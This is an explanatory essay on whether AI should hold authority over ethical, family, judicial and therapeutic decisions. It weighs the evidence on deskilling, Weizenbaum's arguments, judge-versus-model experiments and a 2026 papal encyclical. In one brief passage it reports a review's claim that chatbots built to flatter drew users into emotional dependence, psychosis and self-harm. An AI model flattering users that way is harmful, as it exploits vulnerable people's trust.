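# Limits on AI authority over ethical and relational decisions, and the evidence on weakened human reasoning

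## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

People now use AI in decisions about how to raise, teach, judge, treat and care for one another. Some of this happens in institutions, where software scores families or patients, but much of it happens at home. Time (2026) lists tutor, friend and therapist among the once human-only roles that AI now fills.

Suppose a father finds a vape in his fifteen-year-old daughter's school bag. He asks a chatbot whether to confront her that evening or wait. The reply is sensible and he follows it. People object to using a chatbot this way for two different reasons, which they often don't distinguish.

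One objection is that the decision was his to make, because some decisions should stay with people however good the machine is. The chatbot may well know more about adolescents than he does, but he is her father, and he is the one who will have to answer to her for what he did. Experiments on the quality of the advice cannot refute this claim, because the people who hold it do not predict that the advice will turn out badly. The claim has to be judged by arguments about what a parent owes a child and who can answer for a mistake.

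The other objection is that if the father asks the chatbot every time, he may get worse at working such things out himself, and sooner or later he will have to talk to his daughter with no time to consult it. The objection assumes that reliance damages abilities people need, which is a claim about cause and effect and could be false.

Neither claim depends on chatbots giving bad advice today, which is a separate complaint that better systems could resolve. The two claims are also independent, since someone can hold that the decision belongs to the father and think that asking a chatbot does him no harm, or worry about his abilities and see nothing wrong in principle with a machine deciding. But a rule that keeps a person in charge depends on that person being able to do the job, so if reliance does erode judgement, it also weakens the safeguards that people build on the first claim.

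### Which decisions, and how much authority

Delegation means letting a machine settle a question that a person would otherwise have settled. Most resistance to it concerns three overlapping kinds of decision. An ethical decision, such as whether a family should stop life support for a grandmother who left no instructions, depends on what people owe one another. A relational decision is itself part of a relationship, so it matters who makes it. If a machine settled whether a sister should forgive her brother, the forgiveness would hardly count as hers. A context-sensitive decision depends on particulars that no general rule or written record fully captures, as when a teacher chooses between a penalty and a quiet word for a pupil's third late essay. The father's question is all three at once, and the chatbot's only information about his situation is what he typed.

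Delegation also comes in degrees, and four levels cover most cases. At the lowest level, the chatbot only informs, for example by setting out what doctors know about vaping at fifteen. At the second, it recommends, telling the father to wait until the weekend. At the third, it decides subject to a person's approval. It picks the moment, writes the message to the daughter and sends it once the father taps "yes". If he taps "yes" without reading the message, the chatbot is in practice deciding alone, which is the fourth level. A parental-control app also works at that level if it detects a purchase, locks the daughter's phone and tells her why, all without asking a parent.

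### Offloading, deskilling and missed learning

The second claim uses terms mostly from psychology and medicine. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to do mental work. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as familiar examples. Each of those tools took over a fairly narrow job, but people can now also hand over summarising, analysing and deciding. Evan Risko, a University of Waterloo psychologist who co-wrote the paper, told Time that AI was creeping into "the things we thought were cognitively ours."

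Offloading, such as writing a shopping list, is not harmful in itself. To identify when it could be harmful, Cash and colleagues distinguish skills, which people learn through practice, from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. A skill will almost certainly suffer if people offload the practice. Basic abilities seem less vulnerable, because decades of research on brain-training exercises have found that people improve at the exercise and at little else, and abilities that are so hard to improve may be equally hard to weaken. But Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly, so years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might change them too.

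How much a person offloads is separate from how much authority the machine has. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a maths problem who might let the AI submit the answer, review the AI's solution first, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to start. They expect a different effect on the student in each case. Similarly, the father can formally make every decision himself, with the machine only recommending, and still do none of the thinking.

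Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. Missed learning means never acquiring the skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Medical writers usually call missed learning "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces that term to Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning a skill wrongly from an AI system's mistakes.

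Missed learning matters most for children, since they have the most still to learn. A child who has always asked a chatbot how to end a quarrel has no earlier skill to compare with or recover, as an adult who stopped practising would, and may also lack the judgement to notice when the chatbot is wrong. The loss is also hard for others to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, conjectures that tests for deterioration will miss a skill that never formed, because they assume the learner once had it.

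The concern also applies to adults, because their expertise is uneven. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician can still be close to a beginner with an unfamiliar presentation. Similarly, a man who has spent fifteen years raising a child may be just as new to raising a teenager.

These claims are inferred from how skills work in general, and there is less direct evidence for them than the confident vocabulary suggests. *AI as Teammate* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown never-skilling directly in clinical trainees. The claims also assume that judgement about people improves with practice and fades without it, as arithmetic and flying a plane do. That is plausible, but the clearest examples in the literature come from tasks with right answers.

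When calculators reached schools in the 1960s, critics feared they would harm children's mathematics. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that those fears proved unfounded because schools protected the core skills and shifted the emphasis to higher-order reasoning. The paper argues that this precedent may not be reassuring now, because AI reaches into judgement and interpretation, the same kind of reasoning that schools chose to emphasise. Still, the precedent suggests that the harm a device does depends partly on how teachers respond to it.

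### How researchers test for harm

Researchers can test a person's reasoning while the person is using a tool, immediately afterwards without it, or weeks or years later without it. The results can differ sharply.

A Turkish school experiment shows why the choice of test matters. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports that pupils with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone sat without AI. The practice scores alone would have suggested that the chatbot improved learning. Delayed tests are less common. In one that Dolan describes, college students who had researched a topic with a chatbot remembered less of it 45 days later than students who had studied it traditionally.

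Performance with the tool measures the person and the machine together. That is sometimes the right measure, since a patient cares more about whether the diagnosis is right than about who could have made it alone. But it cannot test the second claim, because the pair may improve while the person's own ability declines. An unaided test immediately afterwards is relevant to that claim, though a poor score may reflect reduced effort or annoyance at losing the tool, and the effect may pass by the next morning. Only a delayed test can show lasting harm. To attribute that harm to AI, researchers also need a comparison group, ideally randomly assigned, and to call it deskilling, they need evidence that people had the skill before.

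Studies that compare two groups often report Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the group with the higher average scores above about 69% of the other group.

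Much of the published work meets few of these conditions. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies compare people's everyday AI habits with an objective measure of their unaided reasoning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the field evidence that people become less capable on their own and finds one disputed study of doctors, lessons from aviation, and a handful of small or correlational results. It contrasts these with meta-analyses of earlier technologies, which suggest the opposite.

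Critical thinking, in the broad sense of examining claims and reasons before accepting them, also has no agreed test. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews the disagreement and notes that skill at critical thinking correlates only moderately with the disposition to do it, so someone may be able to spot a bad argument but seldom try. The paper also reports a pilot in which 14 students used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner" in a statistics course. The students improved at statistics, and most of their ratings of their own AI literacy rose, but their scores on the Watson-Glaser test, a standard measure of critical thinking, did not change. With 14 students and no comparison group, the pilot proves little about ChatGPT, but it does show how much a conclusion can depend on the measure used.

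### What surveys cannot establish

Two surveys from 2025 have done much to spread the idea that AI weakens thinking. Neither tested anyone's reasoning with the AI taken away.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of that use. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in themselves and in the AI, and whether the AI had made six kinds of mental activity more or less effortful. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. For each activity, they reported less effort in most examples, from 55% for evaluating material to 79% for understanding and organising it.

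In the most widely repeated result, each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with roughly half the odds that a person reported thinking critically. Confidence in one's own ability to do the task was associated with somewhat higher odds.

An easy task could explain both high confidence in AI and light checking of its output, without trust in AI causing people to think less. Someone who asks ChatGPT to make a paragraph sound more professional knows that it can do this and that a mistake would do little harm. Fifty-five participants said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial. A weak skill could also lead someone to rely on AI. Some participants accepted the output because they doubted their own grammar or their ability to write a legal letter. Lee and colleagues did not measure how difficult the tasks were, and they state that their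 analysis "does not establish causation."

The measure of effort is also ambiguous, because less effort can mean less thinking or the same thinking with better support. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. Press coverage kept little of this caution. *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025) warned in its headline of judgement left "atrophied and unprepared". The survey did not measure atrophy. The quoted words come from the introduction to the survey paper, which summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation takes away routine work and leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice they need.

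Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) bears more directly on the claim that heavy users think worse. He surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited largely through social media, and reported a strong negative correlation between their use of AI tools and their critical-thinking scores. Correlations range from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no straight-line relation. The paper gives two values for this correlation, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another.

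A bigger problem is that the scores are based on self-ratings. Gerlich describes the questionnaire as drawing on the Halpern assessment, a test in which people work through problems. Yet all eight critical-thinking questions in the published questionnaire ask people to rate themselves, for instance on how often they compare several sources or how confident they are at spotting fake news. Four of the eight are about how they treat information from AI tools, so someone who reasons well and trusts their chatbot could get a low score.

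The reverse explanation here is that people who never much liked checking sources take to AI more readily because it saves them the effort. Age might also produce the pattern without any effect of AI. The youngest participants used AI most and scored lowest, and they may have differed from older participants in such habits long before ChatGPT. Gerlich writes that the link holds after controlling for demographic variables, but the predictors in the published regression include education but not age. He also presents a mediation analysis, which splits the link into a part that runs through cognitive offloading and a part that does not. Participants gave all their answers at one sitting, so this analysis cannot show whether AI use, offloading or low scores came first.

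The statistics call for some care. In *Correction* (September 2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. He offers the remaining table as evidence that critical thinking varies with AI use, but it has no row for AI use. Its figures for education also match, after rounding, those in the new table, even though the new table concerns a different outcome.

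The correlation can reverse when a study asks different questions. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) used six studies with 1,341 participants in all to build a self-report scale of how far people verify AI output, try to understand how the systems work and reflect on relying on them. More frequent users scored higher. People with high scores also judged a chatbot's claims more accurately in a fact-checking task, so the scale measures more than how favourably people see themselves. These results don't show that using AI makes anyone more careful, since curious and careful people may use it more. Gerlich's opposite correlation is open to the same objection, since less careful people may use AI more.

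Even so, people often treat correlations of this kind as proof. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* describes several of them as "confirming" teachers' fears about their students. In a survey of American faculty cited in *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* (Sarofian-Butin, 2026), 90% believed that AI would diminish students' critical thinking. They may be right, but the survey measures only what they expect. Sarofian-Butin replies that students were not doing well before chatbots either, since American test results had been mediocre for decades and scholars were already complaining that undergraduates learned almost nothing. A finding that today's students reason badly is therefore not evidence against AI until someone compares them with similar students who did not use it.

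## Weizenbaum's argument against computer judges and therapists

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known early case that some decisions should stay with people however good the machine is. In the 1950s he had helped develop a system that let the Bank of America process cheques by machine, but he changed his mind about computers after seeing how people reacted to a program he had written.

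### How ELIZA worked

Between 1964 and 1966, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. He explained in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) that the program didn't understand anything people typed. It looked for keywords, each of which came with templates for splitting a sentence into pieces and rules for reassembling the pieces around a stock phrase.

One of his examples is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". One template for the keyword "you" matches any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule drops the opening words and puts the words between "you" and "me" into a frame, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". None of these steps uses the meaning of "hate". "It seems you love and hate me" fits the same template, and so would a sentence with a made-up verb.

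ELIZA ranked some keywords above others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because a person who complains about everybody usually has someone specific in mind, and ELIZA could then ask who. If a sentence had no keyword, the program printed a remark that would suit almost anything or returned to something the person had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum kept the keywords and rules in a separate file called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who gets patients to talk mostly by reflecting their own words back to them. He chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes entirely from the patient, as does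 any insight the patient credits to the program.

### How people reacted

In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), Weizenbaum described the reactions that disturbed him. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations overnight to examine them, people accused him of wanting to spy on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

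That conclusion goes further than his evidence. A person can want privacy while typing about her life without believing that the machine understands her, just as people who keep diaries don't believe that the paper understands them. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a similar comparison: ELIZA printed its conversations on paper, so a session left a record much like a diary. Weizenbaum's stories show that people quickly confided in the program, but not what they believed about it.

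The psychiatrists worried Weizenbaum more. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote that a developed version of such a program could handle several hundred patients an hour and so help hospitals short of therapists. People still make this argument for therapy chatbots. Colby and his colleagues described the human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker" guided by rules. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where anyone could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars a session.

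Weizenbaum had assumed that a therapist must share a patient's experience, at least in imagination, before being able to help. He was shocked that a practising psychiatrist could propose replacing this with technique. He wondered how a psychiatrist who thought of his own work as following rules saw his patients.

### The argument of the book

*Computer Power and Human Reason* ranges from the theory of computation to the Vietnam War, and Weizenbaum never sets out his argument formally. Its core is roughly this:

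1. Deciding differs from choosing. A procedure can decide, by working out which option best serves a goal that someone has given it. Choosing also involves judging which goals are worth having.
2. Judges and therapists have to choose, and the judgement they need comes from a life lived among other people.
3. A computer has had no such life, so its intelligence, however great, will remain alien to human problems.
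4. Even when a computer reaches the correct decision about a person, it therefore does so on grounds that no human being should accept.
5. So computers ought not to judge people or give them therapy, even if they can.

The distinction between deciding and choosing is part of Weizenbaum's attack on "instrumental reason", which is reasoning about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is good. Berry traces part of this attack to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quotes on government policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". Weizenbaum's complaint is therefore partly about people. A human judge who read each sentence off a table without giving the defendant further thought would also be deciding without choosing.

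Weizenbaum recalls how he and his wife used to stand over their sleeping children without speaking, as an example of what people learn from living with others. He thought that what they shared in those moments could not be put into words, and so could not be given to a computer. He wrote that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle attain, but that this intelligence would always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History). Fifty years of progress in AI do not refute his argument, because he allowed for that progress.

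He was less consistent about how long the ban should last. In one passage he says that, since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Better technology could overcome that objection. But he also says that a computer making judicial or psychiatric decisions would "always and necessarily" do so on unacceptable grounds, and his case for a permanent ban depends on this stronger claim.

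The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a computer's intelligence is alien to the claim that its decisions would rest on unacceptable grounds. An accountant can get a client's tax right without sharing the client's experience of life, so Weizenbaum needs to explain why sentencing someone is different. Often he expresses revulsion instead. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had once asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and McCarthy's own answer was "nothing". In the book, Weizenbaum says that even asking the question is a "monstrous obscenity".

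### McCarthy's review and Weizenbaum's answer

In his review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do, but he saw no reason to forbid them from doing something worthwhile, such as helping psychiatric patients. He compared Weizenbaum's horror at viewing a therapist as an information processor to old religious objections to dissecting the human body. Even the popes, he wrote, eventually accepted that doctors could treat the body as a machine for medical purposes and still regard it as the temple of the soul.

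McCarthy also feared that officials would use a word as vague as "obscene" to stop research. In his later *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity.

Buchanan (1976), also at Stanford, was less hostile. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that readers could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria." That November, Stanford's AI laboratory published his review together with McCarthy's and one by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg in its series of technical reports.

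Weizenbaum had already answered a draft of McCarthy's review in April. Much of *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) protests McCarthy's attempt to link the book to "new left" politics, but it also gives a clearer objection to computer therapy than the charge of obscenity. McCarthy could not see what would be wrong with a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and that one has to ask what harm comes with the cure.

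Surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but Weizenbaum thought that after years of this, many come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects. He wrote that patients must never be led to see themselves that way, and he feared that therapy from a computer would necessarily have this effect.

This objection is about how the treatment affects the patient, while the book's main argument is about the grounds on which a computer decides. The difference matters because researchers could test for the effect by studying whether people who have had computer therapy come to think of themselves as mechanisms. Weizenbaum had no such evidence, only the comparison with surgeons, and he gave no data on surgeons either.

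McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personality. If "cure" is used in that way, damage to a patient's self-image is a side effect, and doctors already have ways of testing treatments for side effects. He thought it premature to work on a computer therapist before anyone understood the mind better, but he did not accept that trying to build one was immoral in itself. The two men were closer on therapy than their tone suggests, because both cared about what the treatment would do to the patient as a whole, though McCarthy wanted to test for effects that Weizenbaum thought he already knew.

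Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed more about whether a computer could understand people. McCarthy pointed out that people who are deaf and blind miss much of the experience that others share, yet develop "world-views surprisingly similar" to everyone else's. The example is weaker than it looks, because a deaf and blind child still has a body and grows up depending on people who feed and comfort her, which is the kind of experience Weizenbaum had in mind.

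Today's language models match neither man's description. They have not lived among people, but they have learned from an enormous amount of what people have written about doing so. How alien they are depends partly on how much of a life can be put into writing. Weizenbaum, thinking of his sleeping children, would have said that writing cannot capture the most important part.

### Acting for the right reasons

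Later philosophers have tried to explain why the reasons for a decision should matter when the decision is correct. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser take up this question in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about weapons that select their own targets. They imagine a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Something seems wrong with what he does, and if so, the fault must lie in his reasons, because a decent soldier in his place would have killed the same people.

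A machine does not hate anyone, but Purves and his colleagues argue that it cannot act for good reasons either. It is more like a soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does. They think this counts against letting machines make life-and-death decisions, but accept that other considerations could outweigh it. Applied to a courtroom, the argument would be that a judge should convict a man because he is guilty, and that a program that reaches the same verdict by finding patterns in text has not responded to his guilt.

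Robert Sparrow's position in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) is closer to Weizenbaum's. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, so that person cannot simply pass it to whoever is best at problems of that type. He adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Advice to forgive means more from a woman who has forgiven her son's killer than from someone who has never been wronged. A machine could produce the same sentence, but it would not have lived a life that gave the advice that force.

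Sparrow's argument works best for moral advice and for choices within a family. It applies less clearly to courts, where people generally want the ruling to depend as little as possible on who the judge is.

The example of the racist soldier is also open to doubt. He surely disturbs people partly because he is dangerous, since a man who longs to kill members of one group may not stop at legitimate targets. If people could rely on him never to break a rule, they would be less uneasy. People also accept some important decisions that are not based on reasons about the individual. Weizenbaum dismissed computer judgements as a more sophisticated way of flipping coins, but some schools allocate scarce places by lottery, and many parents think that fairer than letting a head teacher choose.

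The most direct reply to the right-reasons argument is that the people affected care more about what happens to them than about anyone's motives. A man facing ten years in prison wants the court to get the facts right and to give him the same sentence another judge would. If a machine did both more reliably, it would be odd to tell him to prefer a human judge who gets it wrong for good reasons.

Law has long demanded consistency. Anthony D'Amato's 1977 law review article *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* uses the idea of a computer judge to test whether societies can have "the rule of law rather than the rule of persons." If the law dictates results, it should be possible to program a computer to reach them. If not, judges' personal inclinations may partly determine the results. D'Amato suspected that their influence would be hard to detect from what judges write, because judges are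 so good at rationalising their decisions.

Some people would already accept a machine's ruling. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal writer David Lat, who was contesting a traffic ticket at the time, says he would have agreed to put his case to a "judge-bot" in return for an immediate decision. He suggests that courts might try this in minor cases where all the parties consent. But Lat had little at stake, whereas a mother about to lose custody of her children may care a good deal about having a person listen to her and about who will answer for the result.

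### A war crimes appeal for judges and a language model

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, two legal scholars at the University of Chicago, have tried to test whether a machine would judge more consistently than people. They used an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published in 2016, in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a simulated appeal from an international war crimes tribunal.

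Spamann and Klöhn wrote four versions of the case and gave each judge one. The versions differed in whether the conviction was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal question) and whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically. The portrayal had no legal bearing on the appeal, so a judge who simply applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

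The judges did nearly the opposite. Precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, but the proportion who upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the sympathetic and the unsympathetic defendant. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics, much as D'Amato might have predicted.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved similarly. Posner and Saran then tried several kinds of prompt to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They describe GPT-4o as a formalist, which in law means someone who decides by applying the rules and ignoring other considerations.

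The comparison is less solid than it sounds because the paper included only 31 judges, about eight for each version of the case. A few different votes could have changed the result considerably, and a real effect of precedent could easily have gone undetected. Running GPT-4o many times is like asking one judge the same question repeatedly. It shows how consistent that model is, but little about how others would decide.

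Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a larger experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Some judges had to apply a firm rule and others a more flexible standard, and the researchers again varied which side deserved more sympathy. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges had done so in about half of the cases.

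But Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy had influenced these judges. The claim that sympathy affects judges but not machines therefore rests mainly on the war crimes case, which had 31 participants. The evidence that language models follow the law more closely than judges do is stronger because it comes from both experiments, but it is limited to two simulated cases in which the researchers supplied the facts. In a real trial, much of the work is establishing what happened and whom to believe.

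### Fault or merit

Washington Post columnist Jason Willick wrote, in a piece excerpted by the University of Chicago Law School, that the war crimes result shows "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom." Which one it shows depends on what judges are supposed to do.

If the judges' job is to treat like cases alike, the model did it better. Two defendants with the same legal case should not get different verdicts because one seems nicer. People also tend to feel more sympathy for those who resemble them. On this view, the judges were biased, and their written reasons hid the bias from the defendant and from any higher court.

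The opposite view is that legislators and earlier courts cannot foresee every case, so a rule that is sound in general sometimes produces an injustice. A judge who can feel sympathy may notice this when a formalist would not. The law students' results fit this view to some extent. The students followed precedent as the model did, so perhaps years on the bench teach judges when to depart from it. That would support Weizenbaum's claim that judgement comes from experience of people. But it is equally possible that those years make judges careless about precedent, or confident that nobody will overrule them.

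The war crimes experiment is a poor example of wise sympathy. Spamann and Klöhn chose details about the defendant that were legally irrelevant, so a judge who acted on them was not correcting a flaw in the rule. A better test would use a case in which the rule plainly leads to an unjust result and check whether judges and models detect the injustice.

The result is also a problem for the argument that decisions about people must be made for the right reasons. By that standard, many of these judges failed too, because they seem to have acted on something they would not have been willing to write down. A defender can correctly reply that people are at least capable of acting for the right reasons and that a court can demand better of them, but this does little for a defendant whose judge acted for the wrong ones.

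The result means that keeping judgement in human hands may lead to unequal treatment, a problem Weizenbaum's book hardly considers. It does not refute him, since he expected computers to reach correct decisions some of the time. Consistency also has a drawback, because if every court used the same model, the same mistake would recur in every similar case, and an appeal to a second copy of the model would not correct it. Human judges make different mistakes from one another, so another court may notice them.

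In a summary of their research, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should "support and enhance" human judging rather than replace judges, which in practice probably means informing judges or making recommendations to them. That keeps a person in charge, but it does not settle whether the judge or the model should prevail when they disagree. For example, the model might recommend upholding a conviction that the judge, moved by the defendant's story, wants to overturn. The model is in effect the judge if she always defers to it, but if she is free to overrule it, the unequal treatment remains.

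## The 2026 papal encyclical on artificial intelligence

The fullest recent case for limits on AI authority comes from the Catholic Church. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a long public letter of papal teaching, to AI and called it *Magnifica Humanitas*, "magnificent humanity". He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution.

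Leo addressed the encyclical to "all men and women of goodwill" as well as to Christians, and readers can follow most of what he says about machines and decisions without believing in God. His case, mainly in paragraphs 97 to 107, makes three kinds of claim. Some are about what machines are, and these could turn out to be false of future machines. Others are about how companies and governments use AI, which laws could change. The rest are predictions about what AI does to its users, which researchers can test. Several of the arguments appear at greater length in *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued with the approval of Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis.

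### What a machine lacks

In paragraph 98, Leo cautions that any statement about AI quickly becomes outdated and that even developers have a limited understanding of their systems, because they create a framework in which an AI "grows" and do not design every detail. He is much more confident in paragraph 99, where he writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He says they also lack a moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. He describes a machine's so-called learning as statistical adaptation to data, whereas a person grows through "choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity."

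*Magnifica Humanitas*, a summary by the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, argues that AI should not be put in charge of human intelligence or made responsible for people, because it has no feelings, values or experience of life. Weizenbaum had reached a similar conclusion from the premise that a computer has not lived a human life.

Critics have mostly attacked the confidence of paragraph 99. Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, finds it in some tension with paragraph 98, because if nobody fully knows what goes on inside these systems, it is hard to be sure what they lack. He also objects to dismissing a system because its parts are simple, since a brain thinks even though it consists of atoms bumping mindlessly into one another. Häggström accepts that Leo can reply that people also have immortal souls, but this reply will not persuade readers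 who do not believe in souls.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch. He said his team, which studies what happens inside AI models, had found states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease." He did not claim to know what this meant. A state can affect behaviour as fear does without anything feeling afraid. Robert Long, in *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, reads Olah's remarks as gentle criticism of the encyclical.

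Long also points out that paragraph 233 extends Leo's claim to the future by saying that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience. Even belief in souls may not justify this. Long describes an argument by Brian Cutter, a Catholic philosopher at the University of Notre Dame. Cutter argues that if people met intelligent aliens who behaved much as humans do, it would be unreasonable to deny that they had souls just because their bodies were made of different stuff. He adds that a soul needs a body suited to it, and a rock is not suitable. But if suitability depends on how a body functions, a machine that functioned like a human being could be suitable too. He concludes only that people who believe in souls should give the idea "at least middling credence."

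The National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn't Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* observes that Leo gives no reasons for denying that AI is conscious, though he could have cited the Catholic doctrine that God creates each soul directly. UnHerd (2026) finds his treatment too brief and vague to affect the debate. Dmitrijs Kravcenko argues in a commentary on paragraph 99 that such certainty may repeat past failures of moral imagination. Joshua Treviño considers the Vatican's reasoning strong but warns in Engelsberg Ideas' *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI* that it "risks being overtaken by events".

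The case for limits does not depend on everything in paragraph 99. Feeling is not enough for good judgement, and it may not be necessary. A dog feels joy and pain but cannot decide a custody dispute, while a program that feels nothing might predict better than a tired social worker which home will suit a child. Leo's point about responsibility matters more. *Antiqua et nova* describes a moral agent as someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. A judge who wrongly takes a child away may have to explain her decision to the mother, and she has to live with it. A program can print an explanation, but as far as anyone knows it has nothing at stake in the decision.

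Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, gives an account of human dignity that does not depend on theology. He borrows the philosopher Cora Diamond's point that if killing were the only thing wrong with eating people, nobody would mind eating those who had already died, but people do not regard one another as food. They also give babies names instead of numbers, and they treat dead bodies with solemnity although the intelligence has gone. Harcourt thinks habits like these make human beings special to one another, whatever machines turn out to be able to do. This gives a non-believer a good reason to want a person at a hospital bedside, but it does not show that the same person should choose the dose.

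### What ease and warmth do to people

In paragraph 100, Leo says he thinks AI gives answers so easily, and with such an air of objectivity, that people may stop forming their own judgements. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) quotes his warning that delegation may "encourage excessive reliance and the search for ready-made answers". He also fears that people who get sympathy from a machine may lose the desire to seek out other people, even if they know it is a machine. Neither fear depends on whether AI is conscious. Researchers have begun to test both predictions in experiments on reasoning and studies of companion chatbots.

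Leo concedes in the same paragraph that simulated advice, empathy and friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful." A conservative review, First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, calls this concession "incredibly damaging." It argues that chatbots designed to flatter have already drawn people into emotional dependence, and some into psychosis and self-harm, so a pope should not suggest that they are harmless. Leo's concession does not suggest this, because a chatbot can be both helpful and harmful, as an addictive painkiller can. A warning that denied any benefit would also persuade few of the people who had experienced one.

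The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised a secular version of Leo's worry about judgement in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argued that people acquire moral skills much as they acquire practical ones, through repeated practice in situations that call for them. Someone who looks after a sick parent practises being patient and noticing when help is unwelcome. If machines take over enough of these situations, people may lose such skills or never form them. Vallor called this moral deskilling. She thought technology could also strengthen moral skills if people designed and used it with that aim.

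Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu are more hopeful. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), they propose software that would take a person's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and advise which option fits those principles best. People often fail to live up to their values because they lack information or do not notice their own biases. A shopper who objects to sweatshops, for instance, cannot trace every shirt to a factory, but a program might be able to. The software could also show people where their principles conflict, which might make them think harder.

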